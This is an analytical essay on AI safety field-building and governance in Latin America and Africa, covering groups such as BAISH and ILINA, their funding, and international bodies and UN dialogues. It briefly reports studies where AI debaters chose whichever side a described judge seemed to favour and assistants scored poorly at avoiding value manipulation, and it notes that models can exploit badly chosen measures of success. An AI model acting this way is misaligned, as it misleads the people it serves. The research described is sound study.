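Anyone who wants to write safety tests in Guaraní or Quechua needs colleagues who know how to attack a model and grade its answers. Few people in Latin America have had a chance to learn this. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo started at the University of Buenos Aires in 2024, is the largest group that trains safety researchers in the region. Its work is an example of field-building, which means using courses, grants and groups to bring people into a research field.

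Sprejer studied physics at the university, according to BAISH's *Our Team*, and De Leo dropped out of its master's programme in computer science before winning grants to retrain in AI safety. A sympathetic faculty member emailed students on their behalf and attended most of the early sessions. BAISH's funding request, *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, says that by 2026 the group's WhatsApp community had more than 250 members and 50 to 80 people usually came to its monthly events. Sixteen volunteers did most of the work.

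### From a Friday course to a paid scholarship

BAISH runs a 13-week introductory course, with a two-and-a-half-hour class each Friday afternoon and about as much preparation at home. Participants finish with a small project. On Tuesdays, BAISH runs a workshop where people discuss a recent safety paper and then reproduce its method in code. The workshop probably teaches more than reading alone, because papers often leave out details that matter only when someone tries to run the method. At a separate club, members present papers every other Thursday.

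The course and the workshop both require good English. This makes sense because nearly all the literature is in English, but it limits who can take part. The weekday afternoon hours limit participation further because they are awkward for students with jobs.

The most ambitious step is a scholarship called AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), organised by Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for it, to connect students with established researchers at the university's Institute of Computer Science. According to BAISH, scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month plus a computing budget. Six people took part in the second half of 2025, and the next edition has 15 places. Stipends for the first six would total $21,600, leaving most of the grant for computing, running costs or later scholars.

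AISAR also uses the university's channels. In October 2025 it used a department mailing list to advertise a seminar on Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that tries to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety.

### Can a model argue for something it doesn't believe?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two such systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Most tests of this idea use questions with known answers and treat the model that defends the wrong answer as the liar, even though it may believe that answer.

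Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured four models' beliefs before having them debate. They collected 300 questions without a settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked each model every question five times, then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which no model's view changed with the rewording. Before some of the debates, they described a judge who leaned against the model's view and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, they told a model that put duty above retribution that its judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

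The models tended to choose the side that the judge seemed to prefer. But they were more persuasive when they defended what they had earlier said they believed, which supports the assumption behind debate. The second debater had a significant advantage when it could read the first one's argument before replying.

When another model compared arguments for and against a debater's own beliefs, it rated those against them as better, particularly for clarity and relevance, which is harder to explain. Part of the explanation may be that the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured positions that it and the debaters already held, even when the arguments were worse. Chatbots trained on similar text probably share many moral views. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's prior beliefs could affect the outcome. A test with human judges who disagree with one another would help to isolate the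 effect of the judge's beliefs.

Only two of the paper's twelve authors listed BAISH as an affiliation. Six belonged to FAIR, a research group at the same university whose subjects include alignment and existential risk. Neto writes in his survey that no Latin American university has a technical alignment laboratory. FAIR looks like a partial exception, though it may lack the permanent posts and computing power he has in mind.

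Another paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), brought together people in Buenos Aires, Bogotá, São Paulo and the United States. They had ten AI judges score answers for separate qualities, such as truthfulness and clarity, then trained a small program to combine the scores. To stand in for human ratings, they used a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a chief executive. The program explained about 58% of the variation in these simulated ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores. Nobody yet knows how well the method predicts what real people prefer.

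### Looking for holes in a moratorium

The group's governance work includes *Four Paths to Failure*, which won De Leo and five co-authors first place at a June 2025 hackathon run by Apart Research, which holds short AI safety research competitions. They examined the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a proposal for a moratorium on superintelligent AI, for ways to get around it. According to BAISH, they found four and proposed ten amendments designed to reinforce one another.

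Security testers use the same method when they try to break into a client's network. Someone testing a moratorium might ask what happens if a company moves its computers to a country that hasn't signed. This is an easy way to improve a rule before anyone adopts it. But it can't prove that the amended rule has no loopholes, and a hackathon team has little time to consult the inspectors and diplomats who would have to make it work.

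AI debate and a ban on superintelligence have little to do with Argentina specifically. The work is regional because of where the researchers live, and it fits Neto's first posture, joining the existing field, better than his preferred one of reshaping it. The Goiás study of attacks in Portuguese is a much clearer case of reshaping. The argument that locals notice failures outsiders miss therefore gives little support to BAISH's technical research. The case for that research depends more on finding able people the field would otherwise overlook, and on paying them less than Berkeley would have to.

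### Two programmes that closed

Brazil and Mexico each had a programme that was better funded than Argentina's, and both programmes have since wound down. Condor Camp brought Brazilian university students together for short residential courses on existential risk and later focused on AI safety. The AI Futures Fellowship brought people to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City, for eight weeks in early 2024 to work on research projects with mentors.

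The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. Outreach across the movement's Latin American groups was cancelled because of the bankruptcy, and other funders became slower and more cautious for a while. Some organisers had found other jobs by the time money returned.

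But the dates don't fit. Open Philanthropy recommended $301,197 for Condor Camp in June 2023, after FTX collapsed, and more than twice as much the following year. The Mexican fellowship also took place more than a year after the collapse.

Neither programme seems to have given a public reason for closing. Condor Camp held a camp in South Africa in November 2024, and according to a progress report attached to its *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, one organiser had left for other projects. Condor Camp's co-founder, Renan Araújo, now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank in the United States, although he still describes himself as an adviser to the camp. A team of a few people can easily stop when two of them leave. The Mexican fellowship may simply have run for one season and not been renewed.

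Work in Mexico has continued in a cheaper form. In 2026, AI Safety México ran hackathon sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, and others joined remotely.

### Reports, training and advice

Among the region's other groups, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) has the longest list of publications, though it is based in Spain. Its main report, *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, proposes changes to how governments manage such risks, and a later edition has a prologue by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. In 2024 the group reviewed 36 studies of AI risks and examined how Argentina could feed itself during a nuclear winter.

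Much of the Observatorio's AI work that year was about Europe. It helped draw up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and wrote a report on European supercomputers. It had funding for its AI projects through 2025 but was short of money for other areas. Funding can draw a Spanish-speaking organisation into work on Europe as easily as a salary can draw a researcher to Brussels.

AI Safety Brazil and CEGIA, a centre for the study of AI governance, are harder to judge by their publications. According to *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, a directory of groups in the region, AI Safety Brazil offers training on subjects from bias to systemic risk. CEGIA takes part in Brazil's policy debates, and its director of strategy, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris, is advising BAISH on a planned governance think tank. Training and advice may well matter more than reports, but they leave less evidence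 for others to check.

### Who pays

Neto estimates that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has spent roughly $800,000 on building safety capacity in the region, but the grant records show considerably more.

| Programme | Grant |
|---|---|
| Condor Camp, first grant | $301,197 |
| Condor Camp, second grant | $652,465 |
| Research programme at ITAM | $390,155 |
| AISAR | $77,000 |
| Total | $1,420,817 |

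The second Condor figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024). Some of the ITAM grant probably went to people from elsewhere, since Open Philanthropy describes it as support for a "global research program". Condor Camp also spent part of its budget in South Africa, and Neto may have left out grants for existential risk in general. Even so, the two Condor grants alone exceed his estimate.

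They are also more than twelve times the AISAR grant, yet AISAR is the programme still running. It is newer, so this may not last. But being part of a university institute has probably helped, because the institute's researchers will still be there when a grant ends.

BAISH has operated on much smaller sums. Its funding request lists $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, $15,000 from BlueDot Impact (which teaches AI safety courses), $12,500 from Coefficient Giving and $6,000 from Kairos, which supports student groups. The group says its contracts did not let it spend its earlier funding on salaries, so the directors donated the money for part-time staff. The $27,000 grant equals the amount it requested to employ one and a half people for six months, so it may have eased the problem briefly.

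Having four funders protects BAISH less than it might seem to, because two of them, BlueDot and Kairos, have received money from Coefficient Giving themselves. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in the region, several of BAISH's funding sources could shrink at the same time.

National science budgets offer little alternative. Neto found no funding lines specifically for AI safety at the main research councils of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Brazil's national AI plan, which Penna (2025) presented to a Senate committee in *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial*, has five parts. One covers regulation and governance, but none is named for safety research. Researchers can still apply for general AI grants, but they compete with projects that promise better crop forecasts or faster diagnoses. In Argentina they also compete for less money,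 because the government has cut science spending sharply since the end of 2023.

### Whose agenda is it?

When nearly all the money comes from American philanthropists with a particular view of the future, a local dean may suspect that a student group works for the donors. Neto thinks this suspicion makes it harder to build permanent institutions. After the FTX scandal, some professors in Brazil and Mexico reportedly warned students that the field resembled a doomsday cult.

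*1 year update on impactRIO* reports that in 2024 the university of a student group in Rio de Janeiro, which wanted to become a Latin American centre for AI, objected to the group's existence and temporarily stopped supporting it. The organisers partly blame poor communication within the university and don't mention foreign money. The episode shows that an unofficial student club has little protection, but it is only weak evidence that the group's funders were the problem.

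Dependence on a few donors is easier to document. Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Those groups could still apply for funding, but a decision in the United States changed who would judge their applications. The Long-Term Future Fund, which once paid De Leo to retrain, is closing, and its managers are transferring the remaining money elsewhere. Arkose, a group outside the region that introduced experienced professionals to AI safety, had calls with 311 of them. It applied to every major funder of such work but shut down for lack of funding.

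Foreign money has started or rescued many research fields, which is a good reply to the complaint about it. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a crop-research programme that grew into an international centre for maize and wheat, still based near Mexico City. The same year, Argentina's military government dismissed the physiologist Bernardo Houssay from the University of Buenos Aires. He set up a private institute with Argentine donations, and Rockefeller money helped keep its research going. He won a Nobel Prize in 1947 and later became the first president of CONICET, Argentina's national research council.

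Those precedents show that foreign funding does not always make research foreign. They are less reassuring about dependence on that funding, because Mexico's government was a partner from the start and Houssay already had a decades-long reputation in Argentina. BAISH has two young founders and no comparable commitment from the state. If the university paid for even one permanent post in AI safety, the group would depend much less on the next grant.

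### Where the trained people go

BAISH aims to prepare people for useful jobs "be it locally or abroad", so it doesn't treat emigration as a failure. It has helped place at least five members, including its directors, in full-time AI safety work. Another 20 have entered outside fellowships and training programmes. The employers it names include Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, a British careers organisation.

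Researchers can sometimes work for a foreign employer without moving abroad. The preference-model paper lists addresses in Buenos Aires, Bogotá and São Paulo for authors affiliated with Apart Research. Someone who works remotely can earn a foreign salary and still teach a local class, though her employer will usually choose what she studies.

People who leave have a better chance of influencing the companies that build AI, and they can still help from a distance by supervising a thesis or recommending a student. But the region loses possible teachers while it has very few, and one departure can leave a city without a supervisor. The Rio organisers could list only about five Brazilians working full time on AI safety in 2024, and warned that students at their university would not find an adviser who did such research.

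Some people stay involved. Fernando Avalos, a co-author of the preference-model paper, took part in Carreras con Impacto's mentoring programme and later co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Colombia.

Condor Camp has the most detailed figures on what happened to alumni. In its follow-up surveys, 32% had shifted towards AI safety careers and 4% held positions in the field, including a research fellowship. About 70% of alumni replied. If none of the others held such positions, the share among all alumni would be just under 3%. Most alumni therefore had no safety job at home or abroad, so the shortage of jobs may be a bigger problem than emigration, although the survey results don't include where alumni live.

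Organisers elsewhere report a shortage of paid time. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a 2026 hackathon that drew 179 applicants and cost $104 per participant. The organiser concluded that the event was limited by organisers' time, not by talent or money. But money can pay for that time, and BAISH puts the cost of a full-time senior post in Buenos Aires at $3,000 a month. That can't compete with a San Francisco laboratory's salary, but it might be enough for someone who would rather stay.

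Nobody has published a list of where the region's trainees live and work several years after their training. AISAR could easily start one. Its first six scholars finished around the end of 2025, so by 2028 it could report how many still do safety research and how many of those work from Argentina.

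## African governments and researchers on AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plan for the continent's governments based on African conditions, whereas most of BAISH's research would be much the same if its members lived in London. Eleven months later, a study of African governments' speeches and strategies found that they talk much more about adopting AI than about its risks.

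### Familiar categories, African risks

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those from wide use of AI across society). Segun and colleagues kept these categories but changed much of what goes in them.

Under malicious use, Segun and colleagues describe Ghanaian scammers who use deepfakes to impersonate a victim's relatives, and armed groups that make propaganda with free AI tools. They say governments could misuse AI too. Ugandan police said that facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, which alarmed activists who know the government's human-rights record. Malfunctions include a diagnostic tool stopping mid-task because of a power cut. Among systemic risks, they warn that AI could take over the outsourced office work that Kenya and Ghana have spent years attracting,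 and that discarded AI hardware could add to the electronic waste that already reaches Ghana.

The biggest change is in how Segun and colleagues handle loss of control. According to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, the international report treats it as a kind of malfunction and lists biological attacks under malicious use. Segun and colleagues put loss of control next to militarisation and write about armed groups that might hijack AI-enabled weapons. They hardly discuss systems that escape human control on their own, and they leave out biological weapons. This is close to what Neto calls reshaping, but they drop some of the risks that most worry frontier laboratories without arguing that Africa is safe from them.

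Some of the examples are poor evidence about AI. Nigeria's request for the power to delete Twitter posts didn't involve AI. Segun and colleagues claim that AI-altered audio clips worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite a BBC article on misinformation about academic qualifications, which seems to be weak support. The Ghanaian election example is better supported because OpenAI itself reported banning accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments on its own posts.

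### Five proposals

Segun and colleagues want governments to base AI rules on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities that AI affects. Their proposal adapts United Nations standards that apply everywhere.

The proposed African AI safety institute copies a Northern approach more directly. Besides the usual testing and advice, it would examine models developed in Africa and set up local teams to work on problems such as misinformation. Evaluating frontier models takes a lot of computing power, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

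Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes, but Segun and colleagues found no research and policy centre dedicated to AI safety anywhere in Africa. A month later, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched one, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Canadian and British public bodies fund it, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority launched another centre with a partner called AICE Africa. The centre's testing laboratory is still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

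The plan to teach the public about AI responds to a local shortage of skills but uses standard methods: online courses, school lessons and media campaigns.

The early-warning system is the proposal most shaped by local conditions. It would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation in real time on social media, messaging services and radio, with test sets in more than 25 African languages. During Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false rumours led people to attack health workers, so even a few hours' notice could save lives. But software that finds inflammatory messages in Oromo could also help a government find its critics. Segun and colleagues expect the authorities, journalists and communities to act on the warnings. They don't say who should decide which messages are harmful, which is a serious gap given what they write about Uganda's cameras.

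The last proposal, an annual forum, comes from the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which called for a yearly conference on AI safety and security. Segun and colleagues would give the forum a mandate of at least ten years and have it negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. A company can ignore a single country, such as Malawi, more easily than the whole continent. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) similarly presents the strategy as a way for African states to coordinate before international negotiations reach their final stages, though the states would first have to agree on what they want.

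### What governments emphasise

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African states in one index (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This figure overstates what governments were doing, because work by a university or a charity was enough for a country to count. It is also old, since researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its strategy.

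For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) gathered 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined AI strategies and policy frameworks from the Union and thirteen countries, although they give the number of countries as twelve in their introduction.

The researchers read every document in full and rated it by hand, because there were too few texts for statistical software to find reliable patterns. They coded each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific it was about implementation. They used the speeches and statements to sort governments into three groups. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine high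 ambitions with some discussion of risk.

All thirteen national strategies received the top rating for their emphasis on development. On safety, two rated high, four medium-high, one medium and six low. In the speeches and statements, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda were development champions. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda were balancers, and Kenya, Morocco, South Africa and the African Union were governance advocates.

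Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, so their safety ratings can be compared.

| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
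| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |

Four of the nine governments gave safety less weight in public than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. A likely reason is that civil servants and consultants write strategies for other specialists, while ministers often speak to investors and voters.

These ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan don't report whether a second person independently coded the documents. The 35 statements average about three per government, so one speech could change a country's position. They also didn't rate governments elsewhere, and a French or Brazilian minister might sound as keen on AI.

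### Which risks governments mention

Seven of the thirteen strategies rate medium or better on safety, so the stronger finding is about the kinds of risk governments discuss. Iluobe and Selvan call a risk "proximate" if it comes from systems already in use and a government can partly manage it with its own laws. Examples are disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" risks take longer to develop and need international cooperation. They include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced AI that pursues goals harmful to people.

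African governments wrote and spoke overwhelmingly about proximate risks. Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy also covers data colonialism and the power of platforms, both of which come close to their definition of a structural risk. Their conclusion that structural risks seem to get "no attention at all" therefore goes too far.

The structural category also combines worries that different groups hold. Dependence on foreign powers is an old theme in African politics, while AI with harmful goals of its own mainly worries people in the narrow field of AI safety. A government could care a great deal about dependence and never mention misalignment, the failure of an AI system to do what people intend.

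The argument that the South should have more say over AI leaves open who would speak for the South. A country's seat at an international meeting usually goes to its government, and Uganda's government would use that seat differently from the activists who object to its cameras. Researchers have no mandate to speak for the continent either. Iluobe and Selvan list email addresses at the University of Pennsylvania and Cambridge, and British and Canadian public money paid for the African agenda. The researchers' arguments may still be right, but calling them "the African view" would hide a disagreement among Africans.

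### Is safety a luxury?

Governments have good reasons to put development first. Many lack the money for schools, clinics and power lines, and AI could help with several of these problems at once. Mobile phones let many Africans skip landlines, and officials hope that AI will let their countries skip other stages of development. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. On this view, AI safety is a luxury that should wait until a country has met more basic needs.

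Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, abusive surveillance and job losses are already happening, so governments can't postpone dealing with them. They also argue that countries are becoming dependent now, through infrastructure and standards that will be hard to change later. They consider the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial" and say that technology companies encourage the neglect of safety by influencing which issues officials treat as urgent.

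The reply is most convincing when a safety failure would also ruin the benefits of adoption. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. The shortage makes a good tool more valuable, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a bad answer. Making the tool work includes testing for errors like the one mentioned in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), in which machines translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

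The trade-off is more real for structural risks. A government that turned down a foreign company's data centre to avoid dependence could lose jobs and computing power that it needs now. Even attending international safety talks takes time that officials could spend on the clinics. Iluobe and Selvan show why waiting is risky, but they don't estimate what governments would give up by acting now.

### What ILINA and AI Safety Cape Town have produced

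The paper by Ireri and colleagues comes from the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research programme on AI safety. The programme's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Cecil Abungu*. He also helped write the African agenda, but the Ireri paper is much closer to AI safety in the narrow sense.

Safety testers plan for disasters above a certain size, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly 150% of Kenya's. Ireri and colleagues therefore propose planning for any disaster that would cost a country 5% of its GDP, or kill or gravely injure thousands of people. The economic threshold would then be about $180 billion for Britain, $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe,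 Africa's smallest economy.

The British figure is not far below the companies' own, so the new threshold would mainly add disasters that developers now overlook in poorer countries. But the threshold uses the same number of deaths for every country, whatever its size, although losing thousands of people would be a far greater blow to São Tomé and Príncipe than to Nigeria.

Ireri and colleagues keep their list short by counting only harm that is sudden and wouldn't have happened without frontier AI. This excludes most of what concerns Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa. She separates a model's dangerous abilities from "deployment risks", which arise from how institutions use it. Her examples include credit scores that shut out informal workers and welfare software that allows no appeal. A benefits system that caused a thousand deaths over ten years would be a central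 case for her, but Ireri and colleagues would class it as a societal impact. Orembo and Ireri's group both want tests that reflect African conditions, but they would spend a testing budget very differently.

Ireri and colleagues also looked for a distinctly African form of misalignment and found none. A model that learns to exploit a badly chosen measure of success will do so in Lagos as well as in London, because the mathematics of training is the same. But African languages and conditions differ from most training data, so testing models on them may reveal faults that stay hidden elsewhere. If so, developers in California should want test results from Nairobi to help them protect all their users. Neto hopes regional work will have this kind of influence.

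The paper offers a framework for such tests, but it may overstate their cost. It gives a minimum price of $10 per million tokens of output from a leading model and says 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. At that price, they would cost $500. Native speakers' time could easily cost more than the tokens.

AI Safety Cape Town contributed to *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants help people stay in charge of their own decisions. It covers six behaviours, such as not manipulating a user's values. Language models play the users and grade the answers, so the results depend partly on the graders' judgement. The assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

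Nothing in *HumanAgencyBench* is specific to South Africa. Like BAISH's work on AI debate, it contributes to an existing field. AI Safety South Africa, apparently the newer name of AI Safety Cape Town, advertises in its *Community Update* a talk on tests of autonomous abilities that its team developed for the British institute. The group was therefore supplying tests to a Northern institute while Africa had no such institute of its own.

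### Shared worries and different routes in Latin America

Researchers and some governments in Africa and Latin America share concerns about police cameras, weak enforcement, dependence on foreign companies and models that fail in local languages. Orembo reports that at a United Nations meeting in July 2026, a South African speaker demanded rules that reflect developing countries' realities, and Costa Rica's science minister warned that concentrated infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks. But civil war, terrorism and unreliable electricity are much more prominent in the African papers, while the Latin American debate has centred on what citizens can demand from the state and companies. American philanthropists fund most of the Latin American groups, while British and Canadian aid funds the African agenda and the Cape Town hub. African researchers also place more hope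 in a continental body, because the African Union already has an AI strategy and Latin America has no organisation of comparable reach. Latin Americans have relied more on national legislatures and courts. Colombia's Constitutional Court could bind the country's judges with a single ruling, but the African Union's strategy has little effect until each member state turns it into law.

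## Who takes part in international and regional AI bodies

The international network of public AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members. The membership hasn't changed since the network began in November 2024, even though India launched an institute two months later. By contrast, more than 160 countries sent delegations to the United Nations' first meeting on AI governance in July 2026, but that meeting had no power to make rules.

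### The network of institutes

The network's members run joint tests and publish advice on evaluating AI models. They can't make a company hand over a model, and their advice isn't binding. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

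Two months later the members published eight points of agreement. The last, as listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The network's joint language test, for which Kenya's institute wrote the Kiswahili chapter, had found the same thing. This is probably the best candidate for something Kenya helped to change, though Kenya can't take all the credit, since Singapore led the test and Japan and South Korea were also concerned about their own languages.

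The point about languages had little effect on the members' first guidance for outside evaluators, which they completed at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) mentions human languages only in its opening sentence. It mostly covers automated tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, where the gaps between languages had appeared.

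The guidance tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The joint test showed why this matters, but an evaluator could follow the advice with an English-only sample. The guidance also suggests searching transcripts for typical refusal phrases, but a list of English phrases will miss refusals in other languages. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next pay particular attention to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They may return to safeguards later.

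The United States has had a more visible influence on the guidance, which builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST noted in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the February agreement reflected many of its own centre's efforts. It also said that the centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values", and that it would keep advocating for US interests.

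Other members presumably pursue their interests too, but the Americans arrived with a detailed draft. Size helps, but smaller countries have also contributed. Singapore, with about six million people, wrote a follow-up paper on testing whole AI systems, and Canada and France wrote papers on other open questions. Kenya would need enough specialists to write its own drafts, and it would not get them just by having a seat.

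### Kenya's other seats

Kenya has had a clearer effect in the UN Environment Assembly, where every country has a seat. In December 2025 it hosted the assembly in Nairobi and proposed a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI, which the assembly adopted. The UN Environment Programme must now report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, including its use of energy, water and minerals.

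In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku credits this to deliberate strategy. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024. Thigo knew the subject and was already one of six Africans on a 39-member UN advisory body on AI. Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, writes as an admirer and says little about what Kenyans gained at home. The resolution commits the UN to a report, which companies can ignore. Still, it put a subject Kenya chose on the UN's agenda, and no one can show that Kenya's seat among the institutes has achieved as much.

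### A Southern network without governments

Most countries in the Global South are unlikely to have a safety institute soon. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, gave this as a reason for launching the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), the network's other founders are the responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps, a programme that began at the University of Chicago.

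The network's members are research and civil society groups, so it can't make rules. They want to study AI where people use it, for example in clinics, and take the evidence to governments and companies. They announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of models in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
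- better evaluation methods, developed with ITS Rio and applied to AI's effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools for health information help doctors

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what ordinary tests might miss. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot might respond as if she had spilled some water. If the woman is at term, she may be starting labour, but if she is only six months pregnant, she needs to get to a hospital quickly.

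Sibande's example is plausible, but it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. Midwives in Malawi could write down a hundred such expressions, and researchers could count how many a model interprets correctly. That count would help a health ministry decide whether to buy the chatbot.

The network may have the most influence through buying decisions. Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme said at the launch that AI companies had just promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. These promises are voluntary, and Amir Banifatemi, who leads responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, complained at the same event that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A ministry would create a small penalty if it refused to buy a chatbot because it failed the maternity test.

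Thigo called the network "timely but also late" and said Kenya was the only Southern country represented among the international institutes. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, worried that there would be too many networks, since others were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. A small group in Asunción can't attend every network's meetings, and each new network may compete with earlier ones for the same few experts.

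### The first UN dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) described it beforehand as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcomed it as a rare opportunity while other routes to international cooperation are closing.

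Thirty civil society and academic organisations from ten Latin American and Caribbean countries, along with some international groups, prepared the joint position paper *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (Globethics, 2026) for the meeting. The first of their ten demands is that international cooperation should help the region gain more control over its technology, through shared computing power, independent auditors, training that keeps skilled people in the region, and a common UNESCO method for finding each country's gaps.

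The organisations also want an international fund for collecting text in languages that have little of it, with money from the companies that build frontier models. Those companies would have to report which languages their models cover. Civil society would have a right to take part in decisions about AI and could request an audit when serious risks exist. The paper calls for bans on systems incompatible with human rights and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights.

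The broad demands did best in Geneva. CADE lists capacity, infrastructure, human rights, child protection and involvement of groups outside government among the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes two of the areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One is that AI has cultural and linguistic effects and that countries need capacity as well as access. The other is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

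This is close to what the Latin American groups asked for, but many governments and organisations were asking for the same things, so it is hard to credit the groups' paper with the result. The demands that would cost money or impose duties made less visible progress. In its account of the closing, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentions calls for cooperation and practical action, but no language fund, rapporteur or treaty. The Dialogue had no power to create them. A special rapporteur would normally need a decision by the UN Human Rights Council, so the groups will have to lobby there as well.

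The groups want governments to ratify the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds countries that ratify it. Latin American governments could join it much sooner than they could negotiate their own treaty, but this demand fits awkwardly with the paper's emphasis on sovereignty because they would be adopting another text from a European organisation. Sequera Buzarquis, whose Paraguayan group also contributed to the UN consultation, overlooks this convention when she writes that no binding multilateral treaty exists.

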